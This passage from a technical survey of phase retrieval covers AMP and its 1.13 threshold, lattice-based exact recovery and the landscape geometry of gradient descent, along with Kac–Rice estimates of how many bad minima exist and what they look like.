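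F(μ) = α(1 + μ)[(1 + μ)m(μ) − μ], where m(μ) = E[G² tanh(μG² + √μ WG)],

and G and W are independent standard normal variables.

The factor by which a round multiplies μ, which is F(μ)/μ, shows where AMP stops. It varies along the way from no information to the exact signal:

| Stage | Factor on ρ² per round | The signal part grows if |
|---|---|---|
| No information, ρ near 0 | 2α | α > 0.5 |
| Bottleneck, ρ² ≈ 5.5, overlap ≈ 0.92 | about 0.89α | α > 1.13 |
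| Near the exact signal, ρ very large | α | α > 1 |

The overlap grows fastest at the start and slowest when it reaches about 0.92, where AMP gets stuck if α is just below 1.13. For α between 1 and 1.13, the data determine the signal, and AMP would recover it exactly from an estimate already past this bottleneck, but it stops short when it starts with little information. As α crosses 1.13, the final overlap jumps from about 0.92 to 1.

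### Starting from nothing

State evolution does not explain how AMP can succeed from a random start. A ρ of exactly zero stays at zero, because F(0) = 0, and a random start has a ρ of order 1/√d, which tends to zero. Classical AMP theory covers only a fixed number of rounds as d grows, too few to escape from such a small value. Most analyses therefore began with a spectral estimate. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) proved in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* that a spectral estimate is unnecessary. AMP from a random start achieves weak recovery at every α above 1/2 and reaches any fixed accuracy at every α above about 1.13.

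While ρ is small, tanh(ρu√y) is close to ρu√y, so h reduces to ρu(y − 1). Each measurement then has a weight equal to the amount by which its reading exceeds the average. A round multiplies the signal part by α times the average of y(y − 1), which is 2α. Before rescaling, the noise it adds has a standard deviation of √(2α), since the average of (y − 1)² is 2. Rescaling the noise to size one leaves

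ρ_new ≈ √(2α) ρ + a random kick,

so ρ grows on average only if α exceeds 1/2.

The proof follows AMP through three phases. In the first, the random kicks have variance about 5/d, so for 10,000 unknowns a typical kick is 0.022, roughly twice the size of the initial ρ. The kicks can push the estimate toward θ* or −θ*, and the factor √(2α) amplifies the resulting imbalance until |ρ| is of order n^{−1/4}. In the second phase, ρ dominates the kicks and grows geometrically until it reaches a size that does not depend on d. In the third, AMP follows state evolution to the value at which it stalls if α is below 1.13, and toward the signal otherwise.

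Each of the first two phases takes on the order of log n rounds. At α = 1 the growth factor per round is √2, so growing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 11 rounds if that rate held throughout. Growing from 0.001, the typical starting value for a million unknowns, would take about 18. Growth is much slower close to the threshold. At α = 0.51 the factor is only 1.01, and growing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 400 rounds.

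The hard part of the proof was to show that the errors in the state-evolution description stay small for as many rounds as a random start needs. Several recent analyses cover only about log n / log log n rounds, which is slightly too few. Between the two thresholds, Chen, Shen and Xu control the errors for nearly n^{1/3} rounds by tracking the leading part of the error that remains after the Onsager corrections.

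Their analysis also connects AMP to the spectral method. In the early rounds AMP is nearly linear, and any fixed point of this linear iteration is an eigenvector of M with Mondelli and Montanari's choice of T. AMP with a random start therefore approximately computes the best spectral estimate before it reaches the signal. The proof depends on the rotational symmetry of Gaussian measurements, but in simulations with random ±1 entries the final overlap followed the same curve.

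### Complex signals and other measurements

For complex signals, weak recovery begins at α = 1 and exact recovery is possible in principle above α = 2, twice the real values. Mondelli and Montanari suggest an intuition for the doubling: a complex signal has twice as many real unknowns, but each measurement still gives one equation. AMP's threshold less than doubles, to about 2.027, as Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues calculated in *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (2020). The range of α in which the data determine the signal but AMP fails is therefore only 0.027 wide, compared with 0.13 for real signals.

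They also calculated the thresholds for non-Gaussian measurement matrices, including random matrices whose columns are exactly orthogonal and of equal length.

| Measurements | AMP beats a guess | Exact recovery possible in principle | AMP recovers the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | about 1.13 |
| Complex Gaussian | 1 | 2 | about 2.027 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | about 1.584 |
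| Complex, orthogonal columns | 2 | 2 | about 2.265 |

When the measurement matrix is real with orthogonal columns and α is between 1 and 1.5, the measurements determine the signal completely, but AMP does no better than guessing. In the complex case, no method beats guessing below α = 2, and exact recovery is possible in principle as soon as α exceeds 2. The Gaussian thresholds therefore do not hold for all random matrices.

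In an experiment closer to optics, they used a version of AMP designed for such matrices to recover a 77 × 102 image from measurements made with a randomly subsampled Fourier matrix. Recovery was perfect from α = 2.3, just above the 2.265 calculated for random matrices with orthogonal columns, even though a photograph is very different from the random signal the theory assumes.

### Is the gap between 1 and 1.13 really hard?

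Theorists call the range between α = 1 and 1.13 a statistical-to-algorithmic gap. The conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed in this gap comes from statistical physics, where many researchers expect AMP to be the best polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. For several estimation problems, AMP has been proved optimal among broad classes of first-order methods that run for a fixed number of steps. Extending this result to all efficient algorithms is an assumption, as Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues acknowledge.

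The stronger conjecture is false for noiseless data. Song and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the signal from d + 1 Gaussian measurements, with failure probability exponentially small in d. They credit Alexandr Andoni, Daniel Hsu, Kevin Shi and Xiaorui Sun with obtaining the same measurement count in 2017 by a very similar method.

The method uses arithmetic instead of averages. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ = 0, and the coefficients λᵢ are easy to compute. Taking the inner product with the signal gives

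Σᵢ εᵢ λᵢ√yᵢ = 0,

where εᵢ is the missing sign of measurement i. Everything in this equation is known except the signs. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0 and the square roots of the readings are 2, 1 and 3, so 2ε₁ + ε₂ − 3ε₃ = 0. The only solutions in signs are all plus and all minus. Once the signs are known, an ordinary linear system gives the signal.

The signs are small whole numbers that make a sum of known real numbers vanish, and the LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, can be used to find such numbers. LLL looks for short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. It runs in polynomial time but guarantees only a vector within a factor of 2^{m/2} of the shortest, where m is the dimension of the lattice, as *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction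 and Integer Relation* (2019) explains. The search succeeds if every false solution is more than 2^{m/2} times as long as the true one, which is almost certainly the case for random real numbers known to enough digits.

The method's weakness is the number of digits it needs. The proof by Song and colleagues keeps on the order of d³ binary digits and tolerates an error in each reading of at most about e^{−(d log d)³}. For ten unknowns, that is about 10⁻⁵³⁰⁰, a precision no real detector could reach. They also note that the running time grows faster than d⁵. A 100 × 100 image would therefore take more than 10²⁰ operations, and no computer could process such precise readings at that size.

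Lattice methods have also overturned evidence of hardness in problems other than phase retrieval. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) uses LLL to solve three noiseless problems with d + 1 samples each. Earlier algorithms needed about d² samples in general, and lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms had suggested that many of these cases were hard. The failure of certain families of algorithms is therefore weak evidence about algorithms that exploit exact arithmetic.

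The conjecture may still hold when the measurements contain ordinary noise. Song and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for learning a neuron whose activation is a rapidly oscillating cosine. They show that when the noise shrinks only polynomially in d, an efficient learner would yield a quantum algorithm for lattice problems on which cryptographers rely. Their proof does not cover phase retrieval, whose activation does not oscillate, and they leave open how much noise lattice methods can tolerate in that problem.

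For judging gradient descent, 1.13 is still the fairer comparison, because gradient descent, AMP and the spectral method all work with weighted sums over many measurements, which a little noise barely changes. In the complex case, small noise of variance σ² raises the spectral threshold only from 1 to about 1 + σ². Chen, Shen and Xu list finding the sharp thresholds of other first-order methods from a random start, including gradient descent, as an open problem.

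## With how much data is every minimum a good one?

Gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss, so the most direct way to guarantee that it finds the signal, up to sign, is to prove that it has nowhere else to get stuck. Theorists call a landscape benign if every local minimum is the signal or its negative and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every other critical point. The population loss is benign. With finite data, whether the landscape is benign depends on the number of measurements and the choice of loss.

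A saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue is called strict, and gradient descent almost never converges to one. For example, the function a² − b² has a strict saddle at the origin. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a by 1 − 2η and b by 1 + 2η, so it converges to the saddle only if b starts at exactly zero. In general, the starting points that lead to strict saddles have zero volume, so a random start avoids them with probability 1. On a benign landscape, gradient descent that avoids the strict saddles can converge only to the signal or its negative.

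This argument assumes that descent converges, which takes some work to prove for phase retrieval. The standard theorem, proved by Jason Lee and colleagues in 2016, assumes a fixed limit on how fast the gradient can change from place to place. The intensity loss has no such limit because it is a polynomial of degree four, so a step size that is safe near the origin overshoots further out. In *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval*, Fougereux, Josz and Li (2024) dealt with this by proving that descent paths stay bounded. They showed that, under a condition on the measurements, gradient descent converges to the signal from almost every start if the steps are small enough for that start.

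A benign landscape does not guarantee speed. In 2017, Simon Du and colleagues constructed functions on which gradient descent from a random start takes exponentially long to get past the saddles. For phase retrieval with d unknowns, Chen and colleagues used general-purpose theory to derive a bound of about d³ steps for a version of gradient descent that adds small random kicks. That is a billion steps for 1,000 unknowns, whereas plain gradient descent took about 200 in their simulations. The bound is so much larger because the general theory has to allow for the sharpest curvature anywhere on the surface, while the actual path avoids the regions where it occurs.

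### From d log³ d to d log d

Sun and colleagues, whose theorem for the intensity loss needs order d log³ d measurements, conjectured from numerical evidence that d log d, or even d, would be enough. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*, proved the d log d version for real signals. They divided the space of estimates into three overlapping regions:

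| Position of the estimate | What they proved there | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap below about 0.6 in absolute value | Every critical point has a downhill direction along the signal | Constant × d |
| Overlap above 0.5, and at least a fixed small distance from ±θ* | There are no critical points | Constant × d |
| Within that small distance of θ* or −θ* | The loss curves upward in every direction | Constant × d log d |

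The value 0.6 comes from a short calculation. At any critical point other than the origin, the slope along θ itself must be zero, which fixes the length of θ. Substituting that length into the curvature along the signal gives a number with the same sign as

3A² − BC,

where A is the average of (x · u)²y, B is the average of (x · u)⁴, C is the average of y², and u is θ rescaled to length one. With unlimited data, A = 1 + 2q² and B = C = 3. The curvature is then negative whenever (1 + 2q²)² is less than 3, which means |q| below 0.605.

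With limited data, B can be much larger than 3 in some directions, because a few large projections dominate an average of fourth powers. This helps the proof, since a large B makes the expression more negative. A value far below 3 would hurt, but a constant times d measurements rules that out in every direction at once. The quantity A can also exceed its expected value, but only by a small multiple of √B, which the term BC outweighs. The heavy tail of the fourth power therefore does no harm far from the signal, and the logarithm comes entirely from the small neighbourhood around the signal.

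### Where the logarithm comes from

A rare projection of 4 has a fourth power of 256, while the average fourth power is 3. But it adds only about 0.03 to an average over 10,000 measurements, so it hardly matters at an estimate chosen before seeing the data. A theorem about the whole landscape must also cover estimates and directions that depend on the data, including the direction of a measurement vector. The projection of a measurement vector on its own direction is its length, about √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000.

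The curvature of the intensity loss in a unit direction u is

(4/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · u)² (3(xᵢ · θ)² − yᵢ).

At the signal, (xᵢ · θ)² equals yᵢ, and no measurement contributes negative curvature. The measurement with the largest reading, y_J, has vector x_J. If the estimate moves from the signal along x_J until x_J · θ is zero, this measurement contributes −4y_J/α to the curvature along x_J. With d = 10,000 and α = 5, the largest of the 50,000 projections is typically about 4.35, so y_J is about 19, the contribution is about −15, and the estimate has moved only 0.04. The other measurements together contribute about 8, as they would in the population loss. The total is about −7, so the loss surface curves downward very close to the signal.

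The same calculation for any d gives a curvature of about 8 − 4y_J/α, which is negative whenever α is less than half the largest reading, y_J. The largest reading grows roughly like 2 log n, so α must grow like log d to keep the curvature positive. This construction stops producing negative curvature when α reaches about 10 for ten thousand unknowns, 15 for a million and 22 for a billion.

Liu, Wang and Wu (2023) proved a general version in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples*. If n grows more slowly than d log d, then with probability approaching 1, some points within a distance of order √(log n/d) of the signal have a lowest curvature that tends to minus infinity as d grows. Proving convexity around the signal therefore requires at least order d log d measurements, so the bound of Cai and colleagues has the right order for that part of their theorem.

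This does not prove that the logarithm is necessary for a benign landscape. A surface can curve downward in places without having a second minimum, and nobody has shown that a bad minimum exists near the signal. Liu and colleagues also proved a positive result using a weaker property than convexity, called one-point strong convexity:

∇L(θ) · (θ − θ*) ≥ c‖θ − θ*‖², for some constant c > 0.

Where this inequality holds, the downhill direction has a component toward the signal, so small downhill steps reduce the distance to it and there are no critical points. If n is a large enough multiple of d, the inequality holds at every distance from the signal between a small inner radius and a constant. The bound on the inner radius shrinks roughly exponentially as α grows.

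Together with the two regions where Cai and colleagues needed only order d measurements, this implies that for the intensity loss with real Gaussian measurements, and α above some constant, any bad minimum must lie in a tiny ball around θ* or −θ*. Such a minimum would be almost correct. The missing logarithm therefore concerns exact recovery, since no minimum with a small overlap exists at that α.

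Heavy tails also explain why the condition of Fougereux and colleagues is so demanding. For real vectors, the condition implies that the average of (x · u)⁴ must be close to 3 in every direction u. In the direction of any one measurement vector, that measurement alone adds about d²/n to the average, so the condition requires n to be at least of order d². An earlier version of their paper claimed that a smaller n was enough. They withdrew the claim because it relied on a false inequality and would have contradicted the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

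### Losses that need only order d

Limiting the influence of large readings removes the logarithm. The second derivative of the normalised loss never falls below −4, so one measurement can lower the curvature in any direction by at most about 4/α, however large d is. With the intensity loss, the corresponding amount was 4y_J/α, which grows with d.

Jian-Feng Cai, Meng Huang and co-authors have proved that several modified losses have benign landscapes with a constant times d measurements. These include the normalised loss and smoothed versions of the amplitude loss, which grow only quadratically when the estimate is far from the origin. Fougereux and colleagues identify this slower growth as the feature these losses share. The intensity loss grows as the fourth power, and all the proofs for it have needed extra logarithmic factors in the number of measurements.

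Zheng and Xue (2024), in *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval*, studied a loss that also tolerates corrupted readings. It uses the absolute error |ŷ² − y| and rounds off the kink at zero over a width w. They proved that, with high probability, this loss has no bad minima on noiseless data. They also considered data in which a small fraction p of the readings take arbitrary values, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the rest are exact. The landscape then stays benign outside balls around θ* and −θ* with radius proportional to wp/(1 − p). The intensity loss lacks this robustness because a single corrupted reading can be large enough to reshape its surface.

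None of these theorems specifies the constant in front of d, so they cannot show whether the landscape becomes benign at α = 5 or α = 500. The next section gives numerical estimates of that point.

### Following the path of gradient descent

Another way to guarantee success is to follow the path of the algorithm and ignore the parts of the landscape it never visits. Three such analyses use random starts:

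| Analysis | Loss | Start | Measurements | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Intensity | Random, same length as the signal | Order d log¹³ n | Same data at every step |
| Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* | Amplitude | Random, same length as the signal | Order d log² d log³ n | Fresh data in the early steps |
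| Kovačević and colleagues | Intensity, with readings and predictions capped | Random, extremely short | Order d | Same data at every step |

In all three, gradient descent gets within a small constant distance of the signal after a number of steps proportional to log d. The error then shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so reaching accuracy ε takes about log(1/ε) more steps.

Chen and colleagues had to show that the path never lines up with a measurement vector, because its projection on that vector would then be huge. Their leave-one-out method compares the real run with n imaginary runs, each of which omits one measurement. A run that omits the measurement vector x_J is independent of it, so its projection on x_J is an ordinary Gaussian value of at most about √log n. Omitting one measurement out of n barely changes the path, so the real run stays close to the imaginary one and its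 projection on x_J is also moderate. Further imaginary runs, with randomly flipped signs in the measurement vectors, control the small component along the signal. The thirteen logarithms come from the many error bounds in this argument, and Chen and colleagues expected sharper tools to remove some of them.

The theorem also requires a starting overlap of at least 1/√(d log d). With 10,000 unknowns that is about 0.0033, and roughly a quarter of random starts fall below it. The theorem does not cover these starts, but nothing in the simulations suggests that they fail.

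Li and colleagues studied reshaped Wirtinger flow, which is gradient descent on the amplitude loss with a rule for the points where that loss is not differentiable. They split the measurements into a number of blocks proportional to log d and used a new block at each early step. Each early estimate is then independent of the measurements used to update it, so they needed no leave-one-out argument. The ratio of the estimate's signal component to the rest grows by at least a fixed factor per step. Using separate blocks accounts for one of the logarithms in their sample size. The result does not cover the usual practice of reusing all the data from the start.

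### Removing the logarithm from gradient descent

Kovačević and colleagues studied gradient flow on the unit sphere with the correlation loss, ℓ = −yŷ², which is lower for estimates whose predictions are large where the readings are large. They proved that the final overlap with the signal tends to zero if n grows more slowly than d log d, so the logarithm is unavoidable for this version of gradient descent. The flow converges to the spectral estimate with weights T(y) = y, which the largest readings pull away from the signal.

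The theorem does not apply to the intensity loss. On the sphere, the intensity loss equals twice the correlation loss plus the average of ŷ⁴, up to a constant. With d = 10,000 and α = 5, the average of ŷ⁴ is about 2,000 along any measurement vector, while the correlation part can lower the loss there by only about 8. The ŷ⁴ term therefore keeps gradient descent away from the directions that attract it under the correlation loss.

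For their positive results, they replaced z² with min(z², M), or a smoothed version of it, in both the readings and the predictions, where M is a large constant. An experimenter can do this to ordinary data by capping the readings. With order d measurements, capping is enough for weak recovery using the correlation loss, and they proved exact recovery using the squared error between capped readings and capped predictions.

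The proof of exact recovery starts from an estimate of length d⁻¹⁵. The predictions are negligible at that size, so gradient descent multiplies the estimate by the same matrix, I + ηM, at every step. After capping, M has a leading eigenvalue near 6, with an eigenvector close to the signal, and its other eigenvalues are at most about 2. The signal component grows by a factor of about 1 + 6η per step and everything else by at most about 1 + 2η, so the estimate turns toward the signal while it is still tiny. Once its length reaches a constant fraction of the signal's, the proof uses a version of one-point strong convexity to show that it converges to the signal.

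The proof requires n ≥ CM⁴d for an unspecified constant C. The simulations used M = 8, for which M⁴ is 4,096, yet they succeeded at α = 10. Without the cap, the proof fails at fixed α because the leading eigenvector during the early phase no longer points toward the signal.

### What is still unproved

The open case is plain gradient descent on the uncapped intensity loss, from a random start of ordinary length, with n = αd and α a large constant. The landscape results imply that gradient flow from almost every start ends inside one of the tiny balls around θ* and −θ*, but they don't bound the time this takes. Liu and colleagues thought that a slightly larger sample, with n/d growing arbitrarily slowly, should be enough to reach a small error in polynomial time. They left the proof open because it requires bounds on the slope of the loss away from the saddles and on its downward curvature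 at them.

Exact recovery is also unproved at fixed α. To prove it, it would be enough to show either that the tiny balls contain no bad minima or that gradient descent avoids any that exist. Kovačević and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonconvexity near the signal, which their cap removes. Chen, Shen and Xu noted in November 2026 that the smallest α at which gradient descent works is still unknown.

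## What do the bad minima look like, and how many are there?

The theorems don't give the value of α at which the last bad minima disappear. Maillard and colleagues estimated it at about 7.5 for one version of the normalised loss, using the Kac–Rice formula to calculate the average number of minima at each α. For smaller α, the same calculation gives the loss at the bad minima, the curvature around them and how well they fit the data.

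### Counting zeros in one dimension

Let f be a smooth random function of one variable, and divide the line into tiny intervals of width h. Within one interval f is almost a straight line with slope f′(x). It crosses zero there only if its value at the left end is within |f′(x)|h of zero and on the correct side. The probability of this is the density of f(x) at zero multiplied by |f′(x)|h, so steep functions cross more often. Adding up the intervals gives the Kac–Rice formula:

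E[number of zeros] = ∫ pₓ(0) · E[ |f′(x)| given f(x) = 0 ] dx,

where pₓ is the probability density of f(x).

We can check it on f(x) = a cos x + b sin x, where a and b are independent standard normal variables and x runs from 0 to 2π. At every x, f(x) and f′(x) are also independent standard normal variables. The density of f(x) at zero is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and the average size of the slope is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Their product is 1/π, and integrating over a length of 2π gives 2. This is correct because every such function is a shifted and scaled cosine, which crosses zero exactly twice per cycle.

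The formula counts the critical points of a landscape when f is the landscape's slope. If the landscape is defined on a circle and f has two zeros, one is a minimum, where f′ is positive, and the other is a maximum, where f′ is negative. Without the absolute value, their contributions would cancel and the formula would give zero.

### Many dimensions

On the unit sphere in d dimensions, the gradient has d − 1 components, and all of them must vanish at a critical point. The Hessian replaces f′, and the absolute value of its determinant, the product of its eigenvalues, replaces |f′|. The determinant measures how much the Hessian stretches a small volume, just as the slope measures how much f stretches a short interval. The formula becomes

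E[number of critical points] = ∫ p_θ(0) · E[ |det Hess L(θ)| given ∇L(θ) = 0 ] dθ,

where the integral runs over the sphere and p_θ is the density of the gradient at θ. To count only the minima, or only the points in some range of overlaps and losses, the inner average includes only those cases.

The absolute value is hard to calculate with. According to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), physicists who counted the minima of spin-glass energies noticed this problem early. In 2004, Fyodorov's *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes* solved it for one class of Gaussian landscapes by turning the count into an average over random matrices. In those landscapes, the number of critical points grows exponentially with the dimension only when a control parameter is below a critical value.

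### Complexity, and why averages can mislead

Because these numbers grow exponentially, theorists work with the complexity, the growth rate per dimension:

Σ = limit of (1/d) log E[number of points], as d grows.

If Σ = 0.05 and d = 1,000, the average number is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. A function can have critical points even when its complexity is zero. For example, if S has distinct eigenvalues, the quadratic form θᵀSθ has 2d critical points on the sphere, the eigenvectors of S and their negatives, and log(2d)/d tends to zero as d grows. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019) used a case of this kind to check their formulas in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*.

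If the complexity is negative, almost no data set in high dimension has such a point, because the probability of having at least one cannot exceed the average number. With Σ = −0.01 and d = 1,000, at most about one data set in 22,000 has any.

A positive complexity is weaker evidence. Suppose that one data set in e^{0.1d} has e^{0.15d} bad minima and every other data set has just one. The average number is then about e^{0.05d}, again 5 × 10²¹ at d = 1,000, but an experimenter would have to draw about 10⁴³ data sets to expect to see one with more than one bad minimum.

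Physicists call the growth rate of the average the annealed complexity. The quenched complexity uses the average of the logarithm, (1/d) E[log number], which describes a typical data set and is zero in this example. It cannot exceed the annealed complexity. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli derived formulas for both in generalised linear models, the class of problems that includes phase retrieval. They proved the annealed formula and derived the quenched one with the replica method, a physics technique that has given correct answers in many problems but is not a proof. The numbers below for phase retrieval are all annealed.

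### The formula for phase retrieval

Fix an overlap q and consider an estimate θ with that overlap. The loss there depends only on the n pairs (ŷᵢ, y*ᵢ) of predicted and true projections. The gradient and Hessian also depend on the other d − 2 components of each measurement vector, but these are Gaussian and independent of the pairs. Theorists can therefore choose a distribution ν for the pairs, count the critical points at which the pairs follow it, and look for the ν that gives the most. Four quantities enter the count:

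- **Room on the sphere.** The sphere's area is roughly (2πe/d)^{d/2}, and the share of it near overlap q is roughly (1 − q²)^{d/2}.
- **The chance of a zero gradient.** Let A be the average of the squared derivative of ℓ with respect to ŷ. Each gradient component has variance A/n, so the density at zero is about (2πA/n)^{−d/2}.
- **The determinant.** This is about e^{dκ}, where κ is the average logarithm of the absolute eigenvalues of the Hessian. Random matrix theory gives κ for any ν.
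- **The rarity of ν.** The probability that n random pairs follow ν is about e^{−nH}, where H, the relative entropy, measures how far ν is from the Gaussian distribution that the pairs have at a randomly chosen point. For comparison, the probability that n fair coin tosses give 60 per cent heads is about e^{−0.02n}.

Multiplying these, taking the logarithm and dividing by d gives

Σ(q) = ½(1 + log α) + ½ log(1 − q²) + max over ν of [ −½ log A + κ − αH ].

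The last term explains why more data removes critical points. An estimate uncorrelated with the signal can have a low loss only if its predictions match the measurements in an unusual pattern. Each extra measurement makes that pattern less likely, and this penalty grows in proportion to α.

Searching over all distributions ν is impractical. Maillard and colleagues reduced the problem to a search over eight numbers, which takes about a minute on a laptop.

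The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, but the random-matrix calculation gives only the bulk of its spectrum and misses a few eigenvalues outside it. Maillard and colleagues therefore counted the points where at most a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues are negative and the loss does not curve downward in the exact direction of the signal. Every minimum meets both conditions, but so do some saddles, so the result is an upper bound on the average number of minima.

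### How many minima there are, and where

The main results are for the normalised loss with a = 0.01. On the equator, at small α, the bound is positive for a band of loss values. It peaks at the typical loss and falls to zero at both edges of the band. The band narrows as α grows and disappears at α ≈ 7.49. Above that value the bound is negative, so the calculation rules out bad minima. For minima of any loss, the complexity is highest on the equator and falls steadily as the overlap grows, so the last bad minima to vanish as α grows are on the equator.

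At α = 6.5 the bound on the complexity is about 0.007. With 512 unknowns, the average number of minima is therefore at most about e^{0.007 × 512} ≈ 36. With 10,000 unknowns the bound is e⁷⁰, or about 10³⁰. The formula leaves out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, which hardly matter next to 10³⁰ but could easily change 36 by a factor of ten.

Even these figures include points that are not minima. A separate calculation shows that at α = 6.5 the typical point counted has a downhill direction partly aligned with the signal, so the last true minima vanish at some α below 7.49. The threshold also depends on the loss, and Maillard and colleagues found higher values with a = 0.1 and a = 1.

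The condition about the signal's direction makes no difference to the count up to α ≈ 7.0. Beyond that, it excludes some points, and the complexity of minima drops below that of saddles with few downhill directions. The condition is essential because without it, the complexity on the equator stays positive at every finite α, so those saddles never disappear.

A possible reason is that the population loss, the limit of infinite data, is exactly constant along the equator, so any hills and dips there come from the randomness of a finite data set. More data makes them smaller but not necessarily fewer. Each dip is a minimum among points on the equator, but with enough data the loss decreases from there toward the signal and its negative, so the dip is a saddle of the full loss.

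Critical points disappear at smaller α away from the equator. At an overlap of 0.4, no critical points of any kind remain by α ≈ 4.55. With a = 1 and α = 3, the most numerous minima are on the equator, but those with half the typical loss lie at higher overlaps, so the deeper minima contain some information about the signal.

### How a useless estimate fits the data

At a random point on the equator, the prediction ŷ carries no information about y*. At a bad minimum on the equator, ŷ² is close to (y*)² for most measurements, although by symmetry ŷ has the right sign for only about half of all measurements. With a = 1 and α = 3, a typical bad minimum has a loss of about 0.096, compared with 1.93 at a random start. Its overlap with the signal is still zero, so its average loss on new measurements is also 1.93.

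Bad minima are possible because the readings lack signs. Once n exceeds d, a wrong choice of signs almost never fits the readings exactly, but with 2ⁿ choices, some come close.

Stojnic (2025), in *Phase transition of descending phase retrieval algorithms*, derived a limit on how far this can go for the amplitude loss. For an estimate of length one on the equator, his formula simplifies considerably. With probability tending to 1 as d grows, the loss cannot fall below a fraction

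(1 − 1/√(0.727α))²

of its value at a random start, where 0.727 is 2 − 4/π. This floor is about 3 per cent at α = 2, 10 per cent at α = 3, 29 per cent at α = 6.5 and 54 per cent at α = 20. The more data there is, the less an estimate on the equator can overfit.

Stojnic calculates such a floor for every combination of overlap and length. He argues that if this surface slopes down to a single point, the signal, then any descent method will reach it, provided the estimate never becomes longer than the signal. The surface has this shape above α ≈ 1.79, or about 1.4 with a sharper bound. These values are far below 7.49 because the floor gives only the lowest loss available at each overlap, and descent can stop at a local minimum well above it. In simulations by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, gradient descent on the intensity loss from a random start still failed at α = 6. Stojnic's simulations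 came closer to his thresholds, but he started from a spectral estimate and flipped the signs of some entries between rounds of descent to escape traps.

The bad minima are also notably flat. At the most numerous ones, the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum starts exactly at zero, so some directions have almost no upward curvature, and a small change to the landscape could turn them downhill. Physicists call such minima marginally stable. The spectrum changes little as α approaches 7.49, so these minima do not become steadily shallower before they vanish. Minima whose spectrum starts clearly above zero may exist in smaller numbers, but Maillard and colleagues left that calculation for later work.

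### The test against gradient descent

These predictions describe the most numerous minima in the limit of large d, and gradient descent might have stopped at quite different ones. Maillard and colleagues tested this with 512 unknowns and a = 0.01. They first ran gradient descent for 60,000 steps with the overlap held at a chosen value, such as zero, to suppress effects specific to small d. They then ran it for up to 108,000 steps without the constraint. They repeated this 1,000 to 2,400 times for each setting, with new data and a new starting point each time, and studied the minima whose final overlap was within 0.05 of the chosen value.

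| Property of the minima | Prediction compared with simulation |
|---|---|
| Average loss, at overlaps 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | Inside the predicted band, and close to the typical loss, at every α tested |
| Eigenvalues of the Hessian, at overlap 0 and α = 3.5 and 4.5 | Close agreement, including in the tails |
| Second derivatives of ℓ for single measurements, same settings | Close agreement, apart from a sharp feature at zero that the simulations did not resolve |
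| Joint distribution of ŷ and y*, same settings | No visible difference |

The last comparison is the most demanding because a random point would give a plain Gaussian cloud of pairs, whereas the theory and the simulations both give the same sharply structured shape. The simulations with a = 1 agreed with the theory about as well.

This is good evidence that when gradient descent fails, it stops at minima of the most numerous kind, which Maillard and colleagues had assumed only as a working hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence about how many minima there are, because each run ends at one minimum, and a typical data set could have far fewer minima than average, even if those minima look the same. At overlaps above zero, the boundary between success and failure in the simulations also differs from the predicted one. They attribute this partly to the small dimension and partly to their use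 of the average count, and they expect a quenched calculation to give lower thresholds.

The numerical solution also becomes unreliable close to the signal, as the overlap approaches 1, because the distribution of the pairs becomes very narrow. Even a reliable solution would not settle the open question about the tiny balls around θ* and −θ* for the intensity loss, because the formula for minima does not apply to that loss.

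### What mathematicians have proved

In the same month, Montanari and Saeed (2026) published theorems based on the same approach in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*. They consider Gaussian inputs and a loss that depends on the estimate θ only through the projections x · θ, with n/d tending to a constant. They prove an upper bound on the growth rate of the average number of local minima. Like the formula for phase retrieval, this bound reduces to a search over a fixed number of parameters.

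They then give conditions under which the growth rate is zero for one kind of minimum and negative for all others. They call this "rate trivialisation". When it holds, all the minima the theorem covers have nearly the same loss and distance from the truth, although there could still be more than one. If the population loss has a single minimum, the conditions typically hold once α exceeds a constant. Earlier results of this generality required n to be of order d log d.

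Their main example is linear regression with some badly corrupted readings. They use the Tukey loss, which stops increasing once an error passes a cutoff, so outliers cannot dominate. At one noise level, a heuristic calculation puts the threshold at α ≈ 5. To test thresholds of this kind, they ran gradient descent with 200 unknowns from 30 random starting points on each data set. The runs ended at the same minimum above the threshold but in different places below it. As α falls toward 5, the smallest curvature at the minimum falls to zero. In phase retrieval, by contrast, the typical bad minima are marginally stable at every α where they exist.

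Montanari and Saeed say that, below the threshold, rare data sets dominate the average number of minima. Their predictions for gradient descent there were good but only approximate. The gap between average and typical counts therefore matters in practice in a problem closely related to phase retrieval.

Their theorems do not cover phase retrieval with any of the usual losses, because they assume that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is bounded both above and below. For the normalised loss, this derivative is bounded only below, since it grows with ŷ². The intensity and amplitude losses also fail the condition.

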